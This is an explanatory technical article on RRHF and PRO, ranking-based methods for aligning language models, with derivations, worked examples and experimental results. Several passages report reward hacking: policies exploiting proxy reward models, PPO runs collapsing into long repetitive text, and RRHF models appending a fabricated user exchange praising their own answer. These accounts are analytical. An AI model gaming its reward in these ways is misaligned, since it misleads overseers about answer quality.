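# RRHF and PRO: aligning language models by ranking several scored responses

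## What RRHF and PRO were meant to replace

RRHF and PRO are methods for fine-tuning a large language model so that people prefer its answers. Both take several candidate responses to the same prompt, ranked from best to worst, and adjust the model until the likelihoods it assigns to those responses follow that ranking. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced RRHF ("Rank Responses to align Human Feedback") in April, in a paper of the same name. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) followed with PRO in June, in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. The two groups, both with members at Alibaba, wanted to replace proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF was then the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

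### How a model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response. These products get vanishingly small, so people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

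$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of about −2.41. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so the total never rises as a response gets longer, and long answers tend to score below short ones whatever their quality. RRHF and PRO therefore both divide the total by the number of tokens to get a per-token score, −0.80 in this example, and train the model to put these scores in the right order.

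Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest use of log-probabilities. It changes the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of responses that somebody considers good. SFT gives every token in such a response the same weight, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Given one good and one poor answer to a question, SFT trains only on the good one, so the model learns nothing from the contrast between them.

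### The reward model

RLHF is meant to use that contrast. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and that most later work took as its template. Its three stages are SFT, training a reward model, and PPO.

For the SFT stage, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then compared outputs for about 33,000 prompts. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to rank four to nine responses at once. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of four gave 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. PRO's inventors objected to splitting rankings into pairs.

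The reward model learns from the pairs. It is itself a language model, except that its last layer puts out a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

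Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs, which raises the score of the response the labelers chose relative to the one they rejected. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so the absolute level of a reward carries no information. Ouyang and colleagues had to set it by hand, shifting the scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

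### PPO and its four models

In the last stage the reward model stands in for the labelers. The language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become likelier. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in ordinary pretraining text, the objective to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\delta(x,y) \,\big], \qquad \delta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

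Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The difference $\delta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities for a response. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL penalty subtracts this divergence, multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$. According to Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer and keeps its output close to the text on which the reward model was trained.

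The reward arrives once, at the end of a response that may run to hundreds of tokens, and PPO has to decide which of those tokens to make likelier. It does so with the help of a value model, which predicts, from the prompt and the tokens so far, the reward that the policy can expect to end up with. The advantage of a token is the difference between the expected reward after choosing it and the expected reward before:

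$$A_t = Q(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Without the baseline subtracted in computing the advantage, a mediocre answer to an easy prompt could be reinforced more than an excellent answer to a hard one. Wang and colleagues give a proof that subtracting such a baseline removes noise without changing the average direction of the update. PPO then limits each step. Once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set ratio (20% in the PPO runs that Yuan and colleagues compared with RRHF), moving it further does not improve the training objective.

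PPO keeps four models in memory during training: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. It trains the first two and leaves the other two fixed.

People put up with this because it worked. OpenAI's labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Best-of-n, and offline against online training

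A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Only the reward model needs training, but every answer requires generating $n$ responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact formula for the KL divergence between the output distribution after this selection and the original model's. The divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.64 for $n=4$ and 1.84 for $n=16$. Since it grows only with the logarithm of $n$, best-of-n stays close to the starting model. Yuan and colleagues came to see RRHF as a way to train the result of best-of-n into the model, so that it needs to generate only one response at the time of use.

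PPO is a form of online training, which means that it learns from responses drawn from the model as it changes. Offline training uses responses collected beforehand. RRHF in its usual form and PRO on a ready-made ranking both work offline, which saves the cost of generating text during training and also lets in responses from elsewhere, such as answers by people or by a stronger model. The drawback is that a model may drift toward responses that the fixed collection never contained, and then no score or ranking exists to correct it. (Anthropic's researchers use "online" in a looser sense, for a cycle of about a week in which they put their latest model in front of crowdworkers, collected comparisons of its answers, and trained new models on the enlarged data.)

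### Why a reward model's score is only a proxy

The reward model predicts what particular people chose, and those people often disagree. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

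Reward models also make errors in a consistent direction. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how American presidential elections work, using two hand-written answers, one that admitted ignorance and a fluent one that contained subtle mistakes. The models scored the fluent answer much higher. On the Chinese test pairs where Zheng and colleagues' reward model differed most from people, it scored the longer response higher each time, though those responses tended to include invented facts.

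An optimizer will find such errors and exploit them. Over-optimization is the stage of training at which, in the definition of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), further gains in the proxy reward strictly lower the true one. Gao and colleagues measured it. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, play the part of the human. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts and then optimized a policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, under PPO and under best-of-n alike. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

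$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient above. The $\alpha$ term describes the early gain and the $\beta$ term the later damage. Proxy models did better when they were larger or had more training data. PPO also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, so a method that imitates best-of-n may miss some of the possible gain.

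In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Bai and colleagues had set their penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

A gold model only stands in for human judgement, so evidence from people matters more here. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy during training, and the ratings improved a good deal but did not match the reward model's predictions. Training without a reward model does not remove overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on preference pairs. It uses GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true reward and finds that the curve for reinforcement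 learning fits these methods too.

### HH-RLHF, the common test bed

RRHF and PRO were both tested mainly on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless"). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* response, so the response they rejected counts as the better one. The data are divided into three batches by which models wrote the responses.

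| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-n from that assistant, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF models over about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Because the conversation continued from the worse response, the harmlessness data contain few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues say this is why some early policies recommended therapy to users who had expressed any displeasure. A model can therefore get a high harmlessness score on this dataset by refusing.

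HH-RLHF has a more basic limitation for methods that rank lists, which is that it offers only two responses per prompt. Both teams added candidates written by language models and used a reward model to rank the longer lists. On those lists, RRHF and PRO learn the reward model's ranking, which is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Human judgement affects that ranking only through the reward model's training data.

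### The trouble with PPO in early 2023

Yuan and colleagues complained that PPO requires careful tuning of many hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training) and keeps four models in memory, which demands an elaborate training platform as models grow. Song and colleagues called RLHF complex, unstable and sensitive to its settings. Both groups were proposing alternatives, which may have colored their criticism, but Zheng and colleagues, who set out to repair PPO that summer, described the same problems. In their plain PPO runs, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The model had fallen into long, repetitive patterns that the reward model scored highly, and the usual training curves did not reveal the problem. Few open implementations existed to copy from, and each failed run on a large model was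 expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still lists expense among PPO's limitations and attributes it to repeated sampling, policy updates and value estimation.

Yuan and colleagues proposed replacing PPO with RRHF, which penalizes the model whenever it gives the worse of two candidates a higher per-token score. Song and colleagues argued that splitting rankings into pairs wastes information, so their method, PRO, trains the model to rank each candidate against all the lower-ranked ones at once. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued for keeping PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and attributed its weak results on academic benchmarks to poor tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the frozen reference model but trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

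## RRHF: a pairwise ranking loss over scored candidates

Yuan and colleagues built RRHF on the idea that training could make a model's own log-probabilities agree with people's preferences. The same model could then both write answers and judge them. They also wanted the model to learn from any available responses, regardless of source, including bad ones, which are useful because the model can learn to score them lower.

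### The loss

RRHF starts from $k$ candidate responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to a prompt $x$. Yuan and colleagues used six in their main experiments on HH-RLHF. The model generated four of them before training, and the other two were the dataset's chosen and rejected responses. Each candidate then gets a reward $r_i$. People or another language model can supply the rewards, but these experiments used a public reward model trained on the same dataset.

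The model in training scores the candidates as well, using the per-token score:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

A pairwise ranking loss compares these scores with the rewards:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

The sum covers every pair in which candidate $i$ has a lower reward than candidate $j$. A pair adds to the loss only if the model gives $i$ the higher per-token score, and the amount added is the difference between the two scores. Six candidates with six different rewards make 15 pairs.

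Finally, the SFT term raises the likelihood of the candidate with the highest reward, $y_{i'}$, and the total loss is the plain sum of the two parts:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i',t} \mid x, y_{i',<t}), \qquad L = L_{\text{rank}} + L_{\text{ft}}$$

Sampling and scoring can finish before training begins, so training needs only one model in memory, or two if a reward model scores new responses during training.

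Yuan and colleagues present RRHF as an extension of SFT and reward model training. With one candidate per prompt, there are no pairs to rank, so RRHF becomes ordinary SFT. If people supply the rewards, the ranking loss trains a reward model whose output is the per-token score. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classifies RRHF as an "SFT-like" method, which fits the form of the loss, though the ranking loss uses bad responses that SFT would discard.

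### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three candidates.

| Candidate | Tokens | Log-probability | Per-token score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −12 | −1.2 | 2 |
| B | 20 | −18 | −0.9 | 1 |
| C | 40 | −40 | −1.0 | 0 |

The rewards put A first, B second and C third. The per-token scores put B first, C second and A last. Taking the pairs in turn:

- A should beat B, but B scores higher by 0.3, so the pair adds 0.3.
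- A should beat C, but C scores higher by 0.2, so the pair adds 0.2.
- B should beat C and does, so the pair adds 0.

The ranking loss is 0.5. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) derive the gradient of this loss in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*. A misordered pair contributes $p_i - p_j$, where $i$ is the worse candidate and $j$ the better one, so its derivative is +1 with respect to the worse candidate's score and −1 with respect to the better one's, however large the violation. A is the better candidate in two misordered pairs and gets −2, while B and C are each the worse candidate in one and get +1. Gradient descent therefore raises A's score and lowers the scores of B and C. It pushes B and C down equally hard even though the reward model rates B higher, because B already scores above C and their pair contributes nothing to the loss.

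The ranking loss is zero whenever the order is right, whether the scores are −0.90, −0.91 and −0.92 or −0.5, −1.5 and −3. It is also zero if all three scores are equal. In these cases, only the SFT term would still change the model, by continuing to raise A's score.

The ranking loss depends only on the sign of each reward difference, so rewards of 100, 0.1 and 0 give the same loss and gradient as 2, 1 and 0. The user therefore does not need to set the level of the rewards by hand. Yuan and colleagues also argue that comparisons are easier to learn than absolute values. But a near-tie counts as much as a clear win. RRHF treats both orderings as certain, although under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that people would prefer the better response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

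The relative strength of the two parts of the loss is easy to get wrong because it depends on whether the SFT term is summed or averaged over tokens. In the paper, the SFT term is a sum, which is 12 for candidate A, while the ranking loss uses averages. Each of A's ten tokens therefore gets a gradient of −1 from the SFT term and −2/10, or −0.2, from the ranking loss. Averaging the SFT term as well would reduce it to 1.2 and its gradient on each token to −0.1, half that of the ranking loss. The choice changes the balance by a factor equal to the length of the top candidate, which is 10 here. A ranking weight of 1 may therefore have very different effects in different codebases.

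### The missing margin and the missing value model

Yuan and colleagues adapted and simplified the ranking loss from BRIO, a 2022 method for training summarization models. By their account, BRIO adds a margin of $(j-i)\lambda$ to each pair, where $i$ and $j$ are the candidates' places in the ranking and $\lambda$ is a constant. A better candidate then has to outscore a worse one by at least $\lambda$ for each place it is ahead. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the pairs in the example would add 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, for a loss of 1.2. The gradient would be −2 for A, 0 for B and +2 for C, so the margin would remove the push on B's score and strengthen the downward push on C's.

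RRHF drops the margin because the method worked well without it and tuning $\lambda$ takes time. The paper reports no run with the margin, so whether it helps on dialogue data is unknown. Preliminary runs with ranking weights of 10 and 100, the values suggested in BRIO, did worse than the plain sum.

Some later evidence suggests that pushing correctly ordered candidates further apart does not help. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to work out long sums with a variant of RRHF. They sampled eight solutions per problem, which the model itself ranked by comparing them in pairs. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.63% to 39.75%. When they removed the "max(0, ·)" from the loss, so that it kept rewarding wider gaps between candidates already in order, accuracy fell to 36.56%. This change is cruder than BRIO's margin, which stops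 rewarding the gap at some point.

Their variant also multiplies each pair's loss by the logistic function of its reward gap, so that clear wins count more than near-ties. Removing this weighting left accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.62%. This is weak evidence that the size of the gap doesn't matter, because the judge was noisy and the rewards were win rates between 0 and 1, so the weights could only range from 0.5 to about 0.73.

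The absence of a value model has a better justification, because in RRHF the other candidates serve as the baseline. They answer the same prompt, so if a hard prompt lowers all their rewards, this shared drop cancels out of every comparison. The gradient entries always sum to zero because each misordered pair adds one +1 and one −1. In the example, they are −2, +1 and +1.

But the substitution is only partial, because PPO can reward some tokens in a response and penalize others, while RRHF ranks whole responses and weights each one's tokens equally. If a 40-token answer goes wrong in its last sentence, the ranking loss pushes down the log-probabilities of the tokens in the good opening as strongly as those in the bad ending.

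Yuan and colleagues also dropped the reference model. They reason that the KL penalty serves to restrain a policy that keeps changing as it generates its own training data, whereas RRHF usually samples only once, before training. When they sampled from the model during training, they found the penalty was necessary.

### What dividing by length corrects and distorts

Ranking by total log-probability would mostly put shorter responses first. If the reward model had ranked C, the 40-token answer, first, a loss on totals would have had to raise C's total from −40 to above −12. C's average log-probability per token is already higher than A's and only 0.1 below B's.

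The drawback is that the per-token score is no longer the log-probability of sampling the response. In the example, the total log-probabilities are −12 for A, −18 for B and −40 for C, so the model already ranks the responses correctly and is about 400 times as likely to write A as B. But A has the lowest per-token score of the three, so the ranking loss still pushes that score up.

The opposite mismatch is more worrying. Suppose a good answer has 100 tokens at −0.8 per token and a bad one has 10 tokens at −1.0. The per-token scores are in the right order, so the ranking loss is zero. But the totals are −80 and −10, so the model is far more likely to produce that exact bad answer than that exact good one. This example somewhat exaggerates the problem, because what matters is how often the model gives any good answer, and a long answer can be worded in far more ways than a short one. Still,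 a ranking loss of zero does not guarantee that the model will usually write the better kind of response.

Padding also distorts the per-token score. Adding ten highly predictable tokens to A, at −0.1 each, would lower its total to −13 but raise its per-token score to −0.65, the best of the three. The padded answer is less likely than the original, and the padding adds no information.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) describes the trade-off in general terms. Dividing the log-probability by the length is the same as replacing the probability $p(y)$ with $p(y)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For A, B and C these means are about 30%, 41% and 37%. This normalization often makes training numerically steadier and improves results, but the normalized quantity is no longer a strict probability measure.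 Arguments that depend on the probability of a whole response, such as those about the KL divergence from a reference model, therefore do not automatically apply to it.

### How much the ranking loss adds

Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking loss to test whether RRHF's gains came mainly from the SFT term. If they did, one could simply fine-tune on the best candidate, as in RAFT, a method that another group published at about the same time. The starting model was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already trained to follow instructions. They measured the reward model's average score on test prompts, where higher (less negative) is better. Alpaca scored −1.18 before training, −1.14 after fine-tuning on the top candidates alone, and −1.03 with the full loss, so the ranking loss accounted for 0.11 of the 0.15 gain. That difference is larger than the variation they saw between three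 runs of a similar RRHF configuration, which scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. However, the scores came from the same reward model that had ranked the training candidates, and Yuan and colleagues did not ask people to compare the two versions.

Hiss and colleagues got nearly the reverse result on arithmetic. A ranking weight of 0.01 raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.1 points over training with no ranking loss, and weights of 0.5 or more made it worse. Removing the SFT term cut accuracy from 39.75% to 6.69%, below that of the untrained model. This may happen because the model can satisfy the ranking loss without becoming more likely to write the good answer. In the example above, it could lower B and C to −1.3 and leave A unchanged. Hiss and colleagues conclude that RRHF's performance on these problems came mostly from imitating the top candidate, but note that a better judge might make the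 ranking more useful.

Wang, Li and colleagues found that the ranking loss lowered accuracy on school mathematics. They used 1,000 problems, each with eight candidate solutions that ChatGPT had rated from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on reference solutions alone gave 20.82% accuracy. Adding RRHF's ranking loss with a weight of 0.1 gave 18.75%, and accuracy fell steadily as the weight rose.

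| Ranking weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 18.75 | 18.01 | 15.05 | 11.79 | 9.83 | 7.51 |

They blame the weight of 1 that RRHF gives every misordered pair. The worse candidates come from a competent model and are mostly decent text, so lowering their likelihood at full strength damages the model's general ability to write. They had some interest in RRHF doing badly because they proposed a rival loss in the same paper, but Hiss and colleagues saw the same decline at high weights years later on a different model.

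These results are compatible if the value of the ranking loss depends on the task. In open-ended dialogue, a response can be better or worse in many ways, so six candidates give the model a lot to compare. In mathematics, most of the benefit may come from seeing a correct solution. The scaling of the SFT term could also explain part of the difference, since the weights are comparable across papers only if the codebases scale it the same way.

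The quality of the ranking also matters. Hiss and colleagues trained on school mathematics problems that the model already solved every time, so the candidates differed only in the quality of the working. Test accuracy rose from 67.83% to 70.29% with rankings from a stronger model, but fell to 64.57% with random rankings and to 55.43% with the model's own rankings, which tended to reverse the stronger model's order. RRHF cannot detect a bad ranking, so it trains the model to follow whatever order it is given.

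### RRHF as a best-of-n learner

Most of the experiments in the RRHF paper vary the source of the candidates, and the choice matters a great deal. Yuan and colleagues compared the trained model's test reward with the average reward of the training candidates and of the best candidate for each prompt. In the table, "own samples" means four responses that the starting model wrote, and Alpaca-sft is Alpaca after further fine-tuning on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF.

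| Starting model | Candidates | Average candidate | Best candidate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca or Alpaca-sft | Two dataset responses | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Own samples + dataset | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca-sft | Own samples + dataset | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | Own samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca | Own samples + dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
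| Alpaca, second round | New samples + dataset | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round | New samples + dataset | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

With only the two dataset responses as candidates, RRHF brought all three starting models to a reward score of −1.31. This improved LLaMA, which started at −1.89, and Alpaca-sft, which started at −1.46. Alpaca fell from −1.18 because its answers already scored higher than those in the dataset. Adding Alpaca's own samples to the candidates reversed the drop.

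In the first five rows, the trained model comes within 0.08 of the best candidate, however good the average candidate was. This is the basis for the claim that RRHF is a best-of-n learner, meaning that one response from the trained model is about as good as the best of the $n$ responses it trained on. The ablation of the ranking loss also supports the claim. The best candidates averaged −1.00, and the full loss reached −1.03, while fine-tuning on those same candidates without the ranking loss reached only −1.14. Sampling four responses from the original Alpaca at test time and keeping the best gave −0.97. RRHF reached −0.96 with a single response when its training samples came from ordinary random sampling instead of a search procedure.

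The paper's formula does not quite match its claim. The formula equates the trained model's expected reward with $\max_i \mathbb{E}[R(x, y_i)]$, the average reward of the best single source of candidates. The measurements are of $\mathbb{E}[\max_i R(x, y_i)]$, the average reward of the best candidate for each prompt. This second quantity is never smaller than the first and is usually larger, which fits Yuan and colleagues' statement that the trained model beats every source it learned from.

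If RRHF learns to match its best candidates, sampling new ones from the improved model and training again should help more. Yuan and colleagues did this for three rounds, and the test reward rose from −1.02 to −0.96 to −0.94. The reward of the best training samples rose much faster, from −0.95 to −0.77 to −0.65, so the gap between the two grew from 0.07 to 0.19 to 0.29.

Much of that gap seems to come from the models exploiting the reward model. After repeated training, they often continued past the end of their answer and wrote a further exchange in which they asked whether the response had been harmless and helpful and the user enthusiastically said yes. The reward model gave these additions high scores. Yuan and colleagues cut them from the test responses before scoring but left them in the training responses. They report that without the cut, test rewards again come close to those of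 the best training samples. The best-of-n claim therefore holds for the reward model's score, but part of the score that later rounds learned to match did not reflect better answers.

Human annotators saw a small improvement in the second round. In 100 comparisons between the first-round and second-round models, they preferred the second-round model 10 times, never preferred the first-round model, and called the other 90 ties.

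### The trained model as a judge

Because RRHF trains per-token scores to follow a ranking, Yuan and colleagues tested how often those scores pick the better response in pairs from the reward model's test set. The reward model picked correctly 68.49% of the time. Alpaca was correct on 45.13% of pairs before training, worse than guessing, and 61.75% after RRHF, which closed about 70% of the gap to the reward model. Since the reward model was wrong on almost a third of the pairs, one would not expect a model that learned only from its rankings to do much better than the reward model. Alpaca scored 46.03% after PPO, but this does not count against PPO, which does not train a model's likelihoods to rank other people's responses.

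Wang, Li and colleagues give some reason to think that models that are better at ranking answers also produce better ones. They fine-tuned four LLaMA models of different sizes and generations on worked solutions, and measured how often each gave a correct solution a higher per-token score than an incorrect one. The rate was around 70% on school mathematics and 62% on commonsense questions, even though the questions came from the models' own training data. Across the four models, it correlated with answer accuracy at 0.93 and 0.98 respectively. Four models are very few, and the larger ones may simply be better at both. In the sweep over ranking weights, a loss designed to improve the ranking made the answers worse, which is another reason not to rely on the correlation.

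### Wombat

The HH-RLHF experiments all optimized for the scores of one modest reward model. To test the method closer to practical use, Yuan and colleagues trained an assistant called Wombat. They took 52,000 prompts from Alpaca's training data and collected five responses to each, two from ChatGPT and one each from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT then read the five responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. The sum of its four ratings served as the response's reward. The ratings could be parsed for about 46,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned Alpaca on these with the ordinary RRHF loss.

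They compared Wombat with other models on 80 test questions, adding up the scores over all the questions.

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Wombat's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 567 | 616 |
| Alpaca trained on ChatGPT's responses | 574 | 612 |
| ChatGPT | 669 | 548 |

The second row is the most informative because both models had learned from text by ChatGPT. Wombat's 38-point lead suggests that ranked candidates from several sources are better training data than ChatGPT's answers alone. But Wombat also benefited from Alpaca's earlier training, and a strong judge picked its best-of-five examples, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ranking loss. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between Wombat and ChatGPT to logical reasoning.

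The sample answers in their appendix give a fair idea of Wombat's quality. When asked to introduce the wombat, the model says it lives in Australia, Tasmania and New Zealand, but New Zealand has no wild wombats. When asked to help a six-year-old work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer, it gives the answer in its second sentence. Yuan and colleagues released Wombat on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as a set of differences to add to the weights of LLaMA-7B. They released the data under a licence that prohibits commercial use.

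## PRO: learning from the whole ranking

RRHF's ranking loss is zero for every pair of candidates that the model already orders correctly. Song and colleagues wanted a loss that uses the entire order, so they applied the reward model's Bradley-Terry comparison directly to the language model, with the language model's own likelihoods as the scores.

This would make PPO unnecessary. RLHF needs reinforcement learning because its objective depends on responses sampled from the model, and gradients cannot pass back through the sampling. PRO's loss is computed from the likelihoods of given responses, with no sampling step, so PRO can train a model in the same way as SFT. In the version published at AAAI in March 2024, Song and colleagues call PRO "an efficient SFT algorithm".

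### From a pair to a full ranking

Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the scores of two responses, whatever their source. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ are $e^{f_1-f_2}$ to 1. Song and colleagues extend this to $n$ responses, numbered from best to worst, by taking the probability that the best one beats all the others at once:

$$P(y_1 \succ \{y_2,\dots,y_n\}) = \frac{e^{f_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{f_i}}$$

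Bradley-Terry covers only pairs, so this step also assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on which other responses are available. Each response $y_i$ is then $e^{f_i-f_1}$ times as likely to come first as $y_1$. The probabilities must add up to one, so $y_1$ comes first with probability $1/\sum_i e^{f_i-f_1}$, the same expression as above.

This probability takes no account of the order among $y_2, \dots, y_n$. PRO therefore drops the best response, sets $y_2$ against everything below it, drops $y_2$ as well, and continues until only two responses are left. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these contrasts:

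$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{f_i}}$$

With four ranked responses, PRO contrasts the first with the other three, the second with the remaining two, and the third with the last. If there are only two responses, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

### The Plackett-Luce model

Statisticians call this product the Plackett-Luce model, after Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975). Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, states it for any function that assigns scores to items. It is like picking the best item on a list, crossing it out, picking the best of the rest, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top item comes first with probability 66.5% and the middle item then beats the last with probability 73.1%, so the full order has probability 48.6%.

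PRO uses the per-token score $p_i$ for $f_i$ and minimizes the negative logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum:

$$L_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}$$

Minimizing $L_{\text{PRO}}$ is therefore the same as fitting a Plackett-Luce model to the rankings by maximum likelihood, with the language model as the scoring function. Song and colleagues also note that PRO resembles contrastive learning, in which a model learns to match a query to one correct item among many wrong ones.

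The PRO paper claims that if $n$ grew without limit, the loss would cover every possible response and the model would be perfectly aligned with people. The claim would make sense if the scores were total log-probabilities. Then $e^{f_i}$ would be the probability that the model writes $y_i$, and the first factor would be the probability that it writes the best candidate, given that it writes one of those listed. But PRO ranks per-token scores and, as with RRHF, putting these in the right order does not determine what the model usually writes. The experiments also used lists of only two to five responses.

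The assumption about odds also causes errors when two responses are nearly the same. Suppose people like a joke and a serious answer to some prompt equally, so each comes first half the time, and somebody adds a near-copy of the joke. The people who want a joke now split between the two, and the serious answer still comes first half the time. With equal scores, however, Plackett-Luce gives each of the three a one-third chance of coming first. It also implies that after a person puts one joke first, the other joke and the serious answer are equally likely to come second, although somebody who liked the first joke would probably like its copy too. In the model, removing an item from the list doesn't change the odds among the rest, so a person's first choice has no effect on the prediction of which remaining item they prefer. Candidate lists that contain several samples from one language model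 are prone to such near-copies.

### The SFT term

Song and colleagues add the SFT term so that the model keeps writing fluently. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{PRO}} + \beta L_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \beta = 0.05\,(l-1)^2$$

where $l$ is the length of the ranking. The weight is 0.05 for two candidates, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five.

The ranking loss also grows with the length of the list, but more slowly than the weight of the SFT term. If all the scores are equal, each of the $l!$ possible orders has the same probability, and $L_{\text{PRO}}$ is $\log l!$, or 0.69 for two candidates and 4.79 for five. Going from two candidates to five multiplies this loss by about 7 and the weight of the SFT term by 16. Longer rankings therefore put more weight on imitating the top candidate, which makes it harder to test whether length itself helps.

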